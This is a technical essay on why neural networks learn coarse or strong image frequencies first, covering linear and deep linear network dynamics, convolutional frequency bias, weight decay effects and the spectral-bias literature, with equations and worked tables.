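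### Learning a component quickly and gaining much from it

So far "learning" a component has meant bringing its weight close to the final value. This may have little effect on the loss. In terms of the distances vⱼ, the loss is

L = L_min + ½ Σⱼ λⱼvⱼ²,

so a component whose weight starts at zero lowers the loss by ½λⱼbⱼ² in total. The variance λⱼ alone determines the speed, but the gain also depends on bⱼ, the coefficient that the best solution assigns to that component.

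Suppose the strongest component carries no information about the label. Its best weight is zero, but it starts at 0.2 because initial weights are usually random. For simplicity, the other two weights start at zero.

| Spatial frequency | λ | Starting weight | Best weight | Time to remove 99% of the error | Total fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 4 | 74 | 0.5 |
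| 16 | 1/256 | 0 | 8 | 1,179 | 0.125 |

The wave at f = 1 settles first by a wide margin, yet it accounts for only 3 per cent of the total improvement. By the time it settles, at t = 4.6, the loss has fallen by about 0.24. The wave at f = 4 contributed 0.22 of that, although its weight was only a quarter of the way to its final value. The network therefore appears to learn the middle frequency first if learning is measured by the fall in loss, but the lowest first if it is measured by how close each weight is to its final value.

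A weight that starts at zero follows wⱼ(t) = bⱼ(1 − e^(−λⱼt)), which early in training is approximately λⱼbⱼt, or qⱼt, where qⱼ is the covariance between the label and the component. Two components with the same covariance therefore gain weight at the same rate at first, even if their variances differ. The weight of the higher-variance component levels off sooner because its best value is smaller. So even in linear regression, the labels determine which weights grow fastest at first, while the input variances determine which finish learning first. Confusing these two effects would make it harder to distinguish the first and third explanations of the learning order.

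### Deep linear networks that start from small weights

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no non-linear steps in between. It can compute only functions that a single matrix could, but it trains differently because the gradient for each matrix depends on the current values of the others.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the case of two weight matrices with whitened inputs, for which every λ is 1. This leaves the correlation between inputs and outputs, which a singular value decomposition splits into modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength s. In an example from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak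 and a rose. One mode separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree.

Suppose that a mode has strength a₁ in the first matrix and a₂ in the second. The network's output then contains it with strength u = a₁a₂, and learning is complete when u = s. Gradient descent gives

da₁/dt = a₂(s − u) and da₂/dt = a₁(s − u).

Each matrix learns at a rate proportional to the other's strength. If both start out equal, these equations combine into

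du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is tiny, it grows slowly, so little seems to happen for a long time. Then u rises exponentially and levels off at s. This S-shaped curve takes a time of about (1/s) ln(s/ε), where ε is the small starting value. Suppose two modes with s = 1 and s = 0.5 both start at u = 0.001. When the stronger mode reaches half its final strength, the weaker one has reached only 6 per cent of its own. In a network with a single matrix and the same whitened inputs, both modes would have covered the same fraction of the way at every moment, so depth alone creates these stages.

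In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, the formula matched both linear networks with small random starting weights and networks with a non-linear hidden layer reasonably well on the same task. They cautioned that the match for non-linear networks probably depends on the problem. The networks learned broad categories before narrow ones, a coarse-to-fine order of concepts that was unrelated to spatial frequency.

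A network can learn during a long plateau in the loss. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) shows that when a deep linear network's starting weights are vanishingly small, it can reach the same classifier as the full least-squares solution while its outputs and the change in the loss are still negligible. This is because classification depends only on which output is largest.

### Wide networks, and why the two theories disagree

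Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, studied deep linear networks as well but reached a different conclusion. They assumed very wide hidden layers and random starting weights of roughly the size that practitioners use. When gradient descent changes one layer, the effect on the whole network passes through the other layers, which in general stretch it more in some directions than in others. In a wide random layer this stretching averages out over many independent weights and becomes nearly uniform. Each of the N layers then contributes one copy of the ordinary linear-regression step. Along principal component j, the error shrinks at every step by the factor

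1 − ηNλⱼ.

Depth speeds up the learning of every component N-fold without changing the order in which the network learns them. The speed does not depend on the labels. Hacohen and Weinshall named this effect of variance on learning speed principal-component bias.

The proof covers the early part of training. In simulations of five-layer networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer, the stretching on the output side stopped being uniform shortly before test accuracy peaked, at about 100 passes through the training images. The stretching on the input side stayed uniform throughout. A second theorem covers this later period with a more complicated formula, in which λⱼ still multiplies the rate of each component.

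Hacohen and Weinshall attribute the disagreement to whitening: if every variance is 1 by assumption, the variances cannot influence anything. This is true but incomplete, because their own formula, applied to whitened inputs, has every component learning at the same speed and produces no stages at all. The size of the starting weights must also matter. An appendix by Saxe and colleagues makes the comparison possible. It allows unequal variances, provided that the principal components of the inputs coincide with the input patterns of the modes. The equation becomes

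du/dt = 2u(s − λu),

which ends at u = s/λ, the best weight b. The time needed is still roughly proportional to 1/s, with λ appearing separately only inside a logarithm. The four cases are then:

| Starting weights | Learning time, whitened inputs | Learning time, unequal variances |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | proportional to 1/s | proportional to 1/s, where s = λb |
| Ordinary size, very wide layers | the same for all components | proportional to 1/λ |

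If one component has λ = 1/4 and b = 1, and another has λ = 1/16 and b = 4, s is 1/4 for both. In a wide network, the first finishes four times sooner. With very small starting weights of u = 0.001, the first reaches half its final strength only slightly before the second, at t ≈ 14 compared with t ≈ 17. For a strong component with no label information, s is zero. A wide network starts with a sizeable random weight on this component and removes that weight before doing anything else. If the weights start near zero, the weight on this component stays near zero throughout.

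Under both theories, unequal variance therefore slows the learning of fine detail when the best weights are similar in size, since s = λb. When the best weights differ in size, the labels can change the order of learning, and more easily in networks that start from small weights. Real networks lie between the two limits, and their inputs rarely line up perfectly with the task. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) examined a two-layer linear network whose inputs had extra variance in one direction. The network learned in two phases, with rapid growth along one direction followed by slower progress along another.

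Saxe and colleagues checked how well the directions line up on MNIST and found that the input patterns of the modes were close to principal components of the digits. The two theories may therefore agree on the relevant directions for this dataset. But ten classes allow at most ten modes, so the check doesn't cover most of the 784 components.

### The optimiser can remove the order

Both theories also assume gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimiser used for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, discards much of the information on which the order depends. It sets all non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to 1, so a weak direction receives as large a step as a strong one. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version in two-layer linear networks and found that all modes grow at the same speed. Weaker modes finish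 first because they have less far to grow. A mode of strength s takes time proportional to √s to learn, whereas with gradient descent it takes time proportional to 1/s.

They then trained convolutional networks with the full version of Muon on MNIST digits that each had one extra bright pixel, whose position revealed the label. Networks trained with Muon began using the pixel much earlier than those trained with stochastic gradient descent, which at first relied on the digit alone. Gradient descent gave better results than Muon on images without the pixel, but Muon did better when they made the pixel in the training images brighter, as expected if gradient descent favours whichever feature is stronger.

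The contrast may be weaker in everyday training. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that Muon's learning speeds are equal when each step uses the whole training set, but that noise from small batches makes learning sequential again.

### From linear to non-linear functions of the pixels

Part of the argument carries over to non-linear models. Kernel regression is linear regression on a fixed, very large collection of non-linear features of the input, so the e^(−λt) calculation applies to it directly, with the variances of the features in place of those of the pixels. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found that a simple formula predicts those variances well for several image datasets. For a feature that multiplies d different principal components together, the variance is approximately

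c_d × λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_d,

where the constant c_d depends on the kernel and the degree d. They proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and found that real images were close enough to Gaussian for it to work.

Because of this, a model can learn how two coarse patterns interact long before it learns to use the finest pattern by itself, which the linear theory does not capture. If the 32-pixel example is scaled so that its total variance is 1, each wave at f = 1 has a variance of about 0.05, and each wave at f = 16 about 0.0002. The product of two different waves at f = 1 then has a variance of about 0.0025, roughly 13 times that of one wave at f = 16. If c₁ and c₂ are equal, the model would therefore learn the product long before the single wave at f = 16.

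Unlike in kernel regression, the features of ordinary neural networks change during training. Karkada and colleagues still found that fully connected networks with changing features learned such polynomials of the images in the predicted order. They used CIFAR-5m, a set of several million synthetic images resembling those in CIFAR-10. The agreement suggests that the pixel variances still matter outside the linear setting, although these networks had no convolutions.

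### Do ordinary convolutional networks follow the order?

Hacohen and Weinshall first checked their theory on trained linear networks, using images of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Weights along the stronger principal components reached their best values sooner, even though the hidden layers were a third as wide as the input. The best weights tend to be larger along weak components, so those weights have further to travel, which could have skewed the comparison. The effect remained when they divided each distance by its maximum during training.

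A non-linear network has no single weight for each principal component, so Hacohen and Weinshall used indirect tests. In the clearest one, they trained 100 copies of a small convolutional network on 2,500 CIFAR-100 images of small mammals in five classes. During training, they tested the networks on images reduced to the first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few passes through the training set and then declined. With 100 or 1,000, it kept rising, and it rose for longer with 1,000. Larger networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

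This is good evidence that the networks relied on the strongest components at first and used weaker ones later. A network that has learned to depend on fine detail may do badly on images without it, so the decline does not show that the networks lost what they had learned about coarse structure.

Hacohen and Weinshall ran two further tests on the order in which networks learn individual images. In the first, they scored each image by how often the networks classified it correctly over the whole of training, so images learned early had high scores. The scores from convolutional networks and deep linear networks had a correlation of 0.85. In the second test, they counted how many leading principal components a linear classifier needed to classify each cat or dog image correctly. This number had a correlation of −0.93 with the scores from 100 convolutional networks, so the networks tended to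 take longer to learn images that required more components.

The correlations are strong, but they don't establish the cause. A cat in a typical pose against a plain background might be easy for any classifier, whether or not input variance governs training. The test with reduced images is more direct because it changes the information available to the networks.

Linear theory matches convolutional networks best at the start of training and less well later. When Hacohen and Weinshall approximated the convolutional networks by linear ones, the strong components settled early, as expected, but many of the weakest hardly changed. The period of close match is also short. A convolutional network typically becomes more accurate than a linear one within one or two passes through the data, so the experimenters had to lower the learning rate to study what happened before then. Their theorem for networks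 with a simple non-linearity also covers only the start of training, and it requires symmetrically distributed inputs.

They suggest that the learning order gradually comes to depend less on the variances of the inputs and more on other factors. Their whitening experiments are consistent with this. When the variances were equalised, separate convolutional networks still learned images in a fairly consistent order, whereas linear networks largely did not.

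## Convolutional networks favour the strongest frequencies, not the lowest

Most of the linear theory so far concerns fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight to every output. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Because the weights are the same at every position, the output is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the image. By the convolution theorem, if opposite edges of the image are joined, the layer only multiplies each wave by a constant, as a stationary covariance matrix does. The constant can change the wave's strength and position but not its frequency. With the 1/n convention, the constant for the wave (u,v) is n times the kernel's Fourier coefficient K̂(u,v).

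Now let a single output be a weighted sum of the convolved image, with weights W. In terms of waves, it is

output = n Σ Ŵ(u,v)* K̂(u,v) F(u,v),

where the star marks the complex conjugate. The output's dependence on each wave is a product of two adjustable numbers that belong to that wave alone. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, proved the general version, in which L layers give a product of L numbers per wave. A fully connected network can strengthen a whole pattern at once, such as the blurred outline of a car. A convolutional network has to assemble the outline from waves, and each wave grows at its own rate.

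### How fast a single wave grows

Pinson and colleagues worked out what gradient descent does in the smallest network of this kind. It has one kernel as large as the image, followed by one fully connected layer with an output for each class. The target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss is the squared error, the learning rate is low, and the weights start out small and random.

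As in Saxe and colleagues' theory of fully connected networks, the correlation between labels and pixels splits into modes. Each mode has a strength s and a pattern of pixels φ, scaled to unit length. Write a(t) for the strength with which the network's predictions contain the mode after t steps, so that learning is complete when a = s. The equations have an exact solution if every class consists of a single image, each image is a single wave, and the starting weights already line up with the modes:

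da/dt = 2ηnd · a(s − a), so a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2ηnds·t)],

where a₀ is the starting value. This is the same S-shaped curve as in a fully connected network, with the learning rate η replaced by an effective rate η·n·d. The n comes from the convolution theorem. The d is 1 for a uniform image and 1/√2 for stripes, because a striped pattern appears twice in the Fourier transform, at (u,v) and at (−u,−v), and each of the two coefficients gets 1/√2 of its length.

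Solving for t gives the time to grow from a small value ε to s − ε:

t = ln(s/ε − 1) / (ηnds).

Pinson and colleagues also print a shorter estimate, dn/(sη), which has n and d in the numerator when they should be in the denominator. The estimate implies that learning is slower in larger images, whereas their solution implies that it is faster. The dependence on 1/s is correct in both.

The first experiment used 16-by-16 images in four classes: a uniform image and three striped patterns, at f ≈ 5.4, 7.1 and 4, with amplitudes of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. The measured curves matched the theory exactly. The network learned the stripes at f = 4 last because they were the faintest, even though they were also the coarsest. Ignoring the logarithm, they took five times as long to learn as the stripes at f ≈ 5.4.

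### Competition between the waves in a mode

Real class differences contain many waves. Suppose that each wave still belongs to only one mode, and write φ̂ⱼ for the amplitude of wave j in the mode's pattern. Starting from small random weights, the kernel's coefficient for that wave then follows, approximately,

d|K̂ⱼ|²/dt = 2ηn |K̂ⱼ|² |φ̂ⱼ| (s − a).

At first a is close to zero and every coefficient grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the wave's amplitude in the mode. All the waves in the mode contribute to a, so once the fastest-growing ones have brought it close to s, the last factor approaches zero and growth stops for all of them, including those that have barely grown. Pinson and colleagues call this a soft winner-takes-all process, "soft" because several waves can win. They call the network's resulting reliance on the strongest frequencies in the class structure, whether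 high or low, dominant frequency bias.

The equation also implies that modest differences in amplitude between waves in the images become much larger differences in the kernel. When both sides are divided by |K̂ⱼ|², the right-hand side differs between waves only in |φ̂ⱼ|. So if the strongest wave's squared coefficient grows by a factor M during training, that of a wave with a fraction r of its amplitude in the images grows by M^r. If M is a million, the squared coefficient grows about 250,000-fold for a wave at 90 per cent of the top amplitude, but only 1,000-fold for one at half the top amplitude.

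This selectivity depends on tiny starting weights. If M is only 100, the half-amplitude wave ends up just a factor of 10 behind the strongest one, so networks that start from ordinary weights should be less selective. Which frequency comes out strongest may depend less on the starting weights. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) trained a two-layer linear convolutional network on artificial images whose high-frequency bands were the strongest. With gradient descent, the network relied most on the same band at every scale of starting weights. But with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that looks for solutions where small weight changes barely affect the loss, the preferred band moved from the weak low frequencies to the strong high ones as the starting weights grew.

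When several modes contain the same wave, the exact equations no longer separate, but a wave learned early has an advantage. All modes share one kernel, and each has its own output weights. The output weight for a wave grows at a rate proportional to the wave's kernel coefficient. If an earlier mode has already enlarged that coefficient, a later mode can start using the wave at once, whereas the coefficient of an unused wave has to grow from almost nothing. The frequencies that dominate the first few modes therefore tend to dominate the final kernel.

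### Shapes, photographs and deeper networks

Pinson and colleagues tested these ideas on two datasets that break the assumptions. One had four 64-by-64 images, of a circle, an octagon, a square and a star. The other had the aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class. The network learned the modes of both datasets one after another in rapid transitions, and at each point in training the kernel was a sparse mixture of the dominant frequencies of the modes learned so far. In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights were mixtures of whole mode patterns.

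On the photographs, the fully connected network had learned all three modes after about 18,000 samples and then began to overfit, getting worse on new images while improving on the training images. The convolutional network needed many more samples but did not overfit. Pinson and colleagues suggest that using only a few frequencies protected it. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

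They then trained deeper networks on all ten classes, with four convolutional layers of 16 channels and 8-by-8 kernels. One version was linear. The other had max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, and ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. Both learned the modes in stages, but the non-linear version learned them later. Both ended with the same mode strengths, but the non-linear network had a lower loss. The non-linear network must therefore have learned something that the class averages do not contain and that cannot be identified from the theory.

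The results for the deeper networks call for further caution because the experimenters made the starting weights ten times smaller than usual, which encourages learning in stages. They also tracked the modes but not the frequencies within them, so the experiment supports the order of the modes but does not test dominant frequency bias itself.

The theory also leaves open whether variance or class differences set the order of learning, because it assumes that all images within a class are alike. Under that assumption, the only variance is between classes and a mode's variance is proportional to s², so the strongest class difference is also the direction of largest variance. A dataset with strong shading unrelated to the labels would separate the two explanations, but it violates the assumption.

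### Why the strongest frequencies in photographs are the lowest

The class structure of photographs is even more heavily weighted towards coarse patterns than the photographs themselves. The power law makes fine waves faint in each image, and averaging over a class weakens them further because objects appear in different positions. Moving an object by δ pixels changes the phase of a wave by 2πfδ/n, so a small displacement hardly affects a coarse wave but can invert a fine one. Fine waves with opposite phases then largely cancel in the average.

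Suppose that objects in 32-pixel images are off-centre along one direction by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. Averaging the images multiplies the amplitude of a wave with f cycles per image along that direction by exp(−2π²f²·2²/32²), which leaves 93 per cent of the amplitude at f = 1, 29 per cent at f = 4 and less than 1 per cent at f = 8. Real objects also differ in shape, size and pose, which blurs the averages further.

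The modes that Pinson and colleagues extracted from the four CIFAR-10 classes match this prediction. The strongest shows a central object on a blue background, which helps to identify aeroplanes. The next is a vague, reddish front view of a car, and the last is a central object on green, which suits birds. The strongest frequencies in such patterns are low, so a network that uses the strongest frequencies will use low ones. Pinson and colleagues accept that low frequencies come first in this case, and say that the exact relation to the frequency principle has yet to be worked out.

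### A preference for few frequencies

The competition between waves explains an earlier result. Gunasekar and colleagues asked which classifier a linear convolutional network ends up with when many would fit the training data perfectly. They assumed two classes that a linear classifier can separate, an exponential loss, full-width kernels, and training that drives the loss to zero while the classifier settles into a fixed direction. Write β̂ for the classifier's Fourier coefficients. The final direction is then a stationary point of the problem

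minimise (Σⱼ |β̂ⱼ|^(2/L))^(L/2), with every training image on the correct side by a margin of at least 1.

For a fully connected network with one output, the corresponding quantity is the ordinary length of β, whatever the depth.

Suppose two waves have strengths of 1 and 2/3 in the class difference. A classifier can achieve a margin of 1 with a weight of 1 on the stronger wave alone, or with 0.6 on each, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1.

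| Network | Weight on the stronger wave only | Weight spread over both |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | 1 | 0.85 |
| Convolutional, L = 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Convolutional, L = 4 | 1 | 2.4 |

Gradient descent leads the fully connected network towards the spread-out solution and the convolutional networks towards the single wave, more strongly the deeper they are. Under the formula, strong waves have the advantage, whatever their frequency, because they need less weight to achieve the margin.

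The theorem describes the end of a very long training run with very small steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies closely related networks, in which each coordinate has its own product of weights. With ordinary steps, the outcome also depends on the step size and the whole path of training. For non-linear networks, *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (2024) describes a similar narrowing, in which the first few layers reduce the image to a representation with only a few frequencies and the last few layers compute the output from that representation.

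Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, tested the preference for few frequencies by adding a faint class-specific signal to about a tenth of the Fourier coefficients of CIFAR-10 images. The signal raised the accuracy of a non-linear fully connected network from 48.5 to 54.9 per cent, and that of a non-linear network with full-width convolutions from 52.4 to 87.2 per cent. The preference evidently persists in networks with non-linear units.

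### Small kernels weaken the competition

Kernels in practical networks are usually only a few pixels wide, too narrow to pass one frequency and block all the others. In a 32-pixel row, a kernel that averages three neighbouring pixels passes 99 per cent of a wave at f = 1, 95 per cent at f = 2 and 33 per cent at f = 8. A three-pixel kernel that blocks f = 2 but passes f = 1 must pass the finest wave, at f = 16, about 34 times as strongly as f = 1. Waves of similar frequency therefore tend to grow together, which weakens the competition between them. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (2021) compared kernels from 1 to 32 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and found that larger kernels led to classifiers with fewer frequencies.

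Small kernels also seem to shift the balance towards fine detail. Ortega Caro and colleagues repeated their experiment with the class signal confined to a ring of low, medium or high frequencies. They scaled the signal to stand out about equally from the ordinary image content in each ring. The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers. Linear networks reach about 41 per cent without a usable signal.

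| Network | Low ring | Medium ring | High ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Convolutional, full-width kernels | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Small kernels, separate weights at each position | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Convolutional, small kernels | 100% | 94% | 98% |

Every network found the low-frequency signal, but only ordinary convolutional networks made full use of the others. The proposed explanation is that a filter confined to a few pixels must spread over many frequencies, including high ones. In separate tests, trained small-kernel networks favoured high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, which has little useful fine detail, so the effect needs suitable images as well as small kernels. The results show that a theory based on full-width kernels may underestimate how readily real networks use fine detail, but they concern accuracy after training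 and do not show which signal the networks learned first.

### Weight decay ties sensitivity to the spectrum

Godfrey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an argument that does not depend on the path of training. Practitioners often use weight decay, which adds γ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This penalty shrinks weights that do not reduce the original loss enough to offset it.

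Begin with a single layer and a squared error. Let τ be the variance of the images at some frequency, which is the eigenvalue λ if the waves are principal components, and let b be the best weight without a penalty. The loss due to that wave is τ(v − b)² + γv², and setting its derivative to zero gives

v = b · τ/(γ + τ).

The weight v is also the network's sensitivity to the wave, or the change in output per unit change in the wave's strength. When τ is much larger than γ, the penalty has almost no effect. When τ is much smaller than γ, the sensitivity is close to zero, because the wave varies too little for a large weight to reduce the error much.

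With two layers, the weight on each wave is a product v = w₁w₂, and the penalty applies to w₁² + w₂². The cheapest way to produce a given v is to make both factors equal in size, which costs 2|v|. The solution is then

|v| = |b| − γ/τ, or zero if that is negative.

In the 32-pixel example, where τ = 1/f², and with b = 1 at every frequency, the remaining sensitivity is:

| Spatial frequency | One layer, γ = 0.01 | One layer, γ = 0.1 | Two layers, γ = 0.01 |
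|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0 |

The second layer removes the finest wave altogether, but it would keep a sufficiently useful one. With b = 4 at f = 16, the two-layer network would keep a weight of 1.44, compared with 1.12 for a single layer.

By the same argument, the smallest possible penalty for L layers is γL|v|^(2/L). The penalty on a weight of 0.01 is a ten-thousandth of the penalty on a weight of 1 in a single layer, a hundredth with two layers and a tenth with four. Because adding layers raises the penalty on small weights relative to large ones, deep networks should drop weak frequencies entirely. Godfrey and colleagues extended the result to networks with several channels and outputs. Gunasekar and colleagues found the same exponent, 2/L, for networks without weight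 decay.

### Training on filtered images

The theory predicts that a network's sensitivity should follow the spectrum of its training images, and more closely with greater depth and stronger weight decay. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by training networks on ordinary images and on high-pass-filtered ones, from which they had removed every wave whose horizontal and vertical frequencies were both at most 8. This filter removes more than a quarter of all waves in CIFAR-10 but less than 1 per cent in ImageNette, whose images are 224 pixels wide. After training, they measured how much a small change in each wave changed the outputs, averaged over test images and over rings of equal f. They trained each network five times from different starting weights.

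The clearest results came from non-linear networks with kernels as large as the image. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, sensitivity fell from low frequencies to high ones. Filtering the images made the middle frequencies prominent in both the data and the sensitivity curves. In both cases, adding layers or increasing weight decay moved the curves closer to the image statistics. A small practical network with ordinary kernels responded similarly to weight decay.

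The evidence for standard architectures is less consistent. The frequency sensitivity of VGG networks, which are plain stacks of small-kernel layers, also depended on the training images. But the effect of depth on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was unclear, because the deepest networks were less sensitive to both low and high frequencies. On ImageNette, the filter made much less difference, though raising the cutoff to remove a quarter of the waves increased it.

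Several results went against the theory. Networks trained on filtered images remained sensitive to the lowest frequencies, although those frequencies had no variance. The starting weights may have been sensitive to them, and training may never have removed this sensitivity because a wave with no variance produces no gradient from the error. This explanation fits the linear networks, but in many of the non-linear networks, training increased the sensitivity to low frequencies.

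Godfrey and colleagues suspect that small kernels, pooling and non-linear units are the cause. This seems reasonable, because a small kernel that responds to waves just above the cutoff also responds to those just below it. A ReLU also turns an alternating pattern into one with a positive average, so later layers receive coarse patterns even when the images contain none.

In ResNets, which have residual connections that add a layer's input to its output, sensitivity differed between ordinary and filtered images, but the predictions about depth and weight decay failed. With stronger weight decay, the sensitivity curves rose more towards high frequencies instead of following the data. Godfrey and colleagues had no explanation for this.

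Contrastive training produced the largest departure. It uses no class labels. Instead, the network learns to give matching descriptions to altered copies of an image and, in this version, to spread the descriptions of different images evenly over a sphere. Godfrey and colleagues trained networks this way on synthetic images with power-law spectra, and sensitivity increased with frequency for every exponent they tried. This is probably because the strong coarse waves would otherwise dominate the descriptions and bunch them together, so the network has to amplify the weak waves to spread the descriptions out. Giving every wave the same variance in the output requires sensitivity proportional to 1/√τ, or f^(α/2), and the measured curves did generally get steeper as the exponent increased.

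Using another contrastive set-up, Torralba and Weiss found that the network was instead most sensitive to a ring of frequencies for fractal images and a diamond for CIFAR-10. The ring shrank as the spectrum became steeper. The spectrum of the images affected the outcome in both studies, but the training objective determined whether the network favoured strong frequencies.

### Learned first, or most sensitive to at the end?

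Godfrey and colleagues measured networks after training, so their results do not directly show the order of learning. Even in linear regression, the frequency with the largest final weight can differ from the one learned first. For example, a wave at f = 1 might have variance 1 and best weight 1, while a wave at f = 8 has variance 1/64 and best weight 3. Both weights start at zero, and t is again the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

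| Stage of training | Sensitivity at f = 1 | Sensitivity at f = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1, no weight decay | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| t = 64, no weight decay | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| End, no weight decay | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| End, γ = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Without weight decay, the network learns the coarse wave first but ends up three times as sensitive to the fine one. With weight decay, it ends up more sensitive to the coarse wave. Each weight also settles at a rate proportional to τ + γ instead of τ, and the fine wave has a lower value to reach, so it takes 16 times as long to learn as the coarse one instead of 64 times.

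The first layer of a network is a real example of a preference that fades with training. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2023) measured how much energy the first-layer filters pass for different patterns. This energy profile differed greatly from that of the starting weights and was nearly the same across datasets, architectures and random starts. For linear convolutional networks, they derived a formula in which the profile depends largely on the covariance of small image patches. As training continues without limit, the layer approaches a whitening transformation, which amplifies fine detail to compensate for its low variance. The formula also fitted ResNet and VGG networks very well.

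The profile stayed the same even when Chowers and Weiss trained the networks on random labels. This result is consistent with either overall variance or class differences as the cause. Classes with random labels still have slightly different average images by chance, and the size of these differences at each frequency is proportional to the spread of the images there. The class differences therefore have the same spectrum as the images, and would produce the same profile as overall variance.

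## Smooth functions first: a bias that does not come from the images

Overall variance and class differences are both properties of the training data. According to the frequency principle, the learning order comes instead from the network, which fits smooth functions first whatever the data look like. The clearest evidence for this comes from experiments without any images.

### Fitting a sum of sine waves

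Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to turn one number z, between 0 and 1, into another number. The target was a sum of ten sine waves:

Σᵢ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ), with k = 5, 10, 15, …, 50

The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units and trained for 80,000 steps on 200 evenly spaced values of z. During training, Rahaman and colleagues measured what fraction of each wave's amplitude the network reproduced. The network fitted the low frequencies first, both when every wave had an amplitude of 1 and when the amplitude rose from 0.1 at k = 5 to 1 at k = 50.

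The version with rising amplitudes is more informative because the wave at k = 50 contributed 100 times as much to the squared error as the wave at k = 5, yet the network fitted it last. The inputs were the same 200 numbers for all ten waves, so this order must come from the network or the training method.

*Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (Xu, Zhang and Xiao, 2018) reports the same order for a stepped version of sin x + 2 sin 3x + 3 sin 5x, in which the fastest wave is again the strongest. But the order was hard to see when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1. With such large weights, the network's output fluctuates strongly before training, and fitting the data points does not necessarily remove the fluctuations between them. The principle therefore describes networks whose output starts out nearly flat, as it usually does in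 practice.

Other methods can produce the opposite order on the same target. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu and colleagues solved a one-dimensional Poisson equation, a standard problem in physics, with both a network and the Jacobi method, a classical procedure that improves an approximate solution step by step. The solution had three strong frequencies. The network got the lowest one right first, while the Jacobi method started with the highest.

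### Why smooth functions are quick to learn

A training step that corrects the output for one input also changes the output for others, usually most for the inputs nearest to it. Write K(x, x′) for the strength of this effect between inputs x and x′. In a very wide network trained with small steps, K stays nearly constant throughout training, and researchers call it the neural tangent kernel. If **r** lists the errors at all the training inputs, gradient descent gives

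**r** ← **r** − ηK**r**.

This is the rule for linear regression again, with K in place of the covariance matrix Σ. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training inputs, and it shrinks as e^(−κt), where κ is its eigenvalue. If neighbouring inputs all have positive errors, correcting one error also reduces the others. If the errors alternate in sign over short distances, correcting one increases the errors at neighbouring inputs, and the corrections mostly cancel. Rapidly alternating patterns therefore have small eigenvalues.

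Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly around a circle. K then depends only on the angle between two inputs, so its eigenvectors are waves, for the same reason that the principal components of stationary images are waves. A wave that repeats k times around the circle has

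κ = 1/(π²k²)

for odd k from 3 upwards, and nearly the same value for large even k. The square comes from the way a ReLU unit switches on and off. Changing one of its incoming weights alters the output on one side of a boundary and leaves the other side alone. Like a sharp edge in a photograph, such a jump has an amplitude proportional to 1/k, and K multiplies two of these changes together.

Learning time should therefore grow as k², so that a wave with k = 15 takes nine times as long as one with k = 5. For inputs spread over a sphere, the predicted exponent is 3. Basri and colleagues tested this by training networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5 per cent of its original value:

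| Network | Inputs | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no bias terms | circle | 2 | 2.15 |
| One hidden layer | circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Five hidden layers | circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Ten hidden layers, residual | circle | 2 | 2.11 |
| One hidden layer, no bias terms | sphere | 3 | 2.74 |
| One hidden layer | sphere | 3 | 2.87 |
| Ten hidden layers, residual | sphere | 3 | 3.13 |

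The match is good, even for deep networks that the theory does not cover. Basri and colleagues summarise the trend as k^d, which agrees with their results only if d is the number of coordinates of each input (two for a circle and three for a sphere). Applied literally to images with 784 pixels, the formula would mean that networks could learn only the smoothest functions in practice. But images aren't spread evenly over a sphere in pixel space, so the rates must depend on how the images are arranged.

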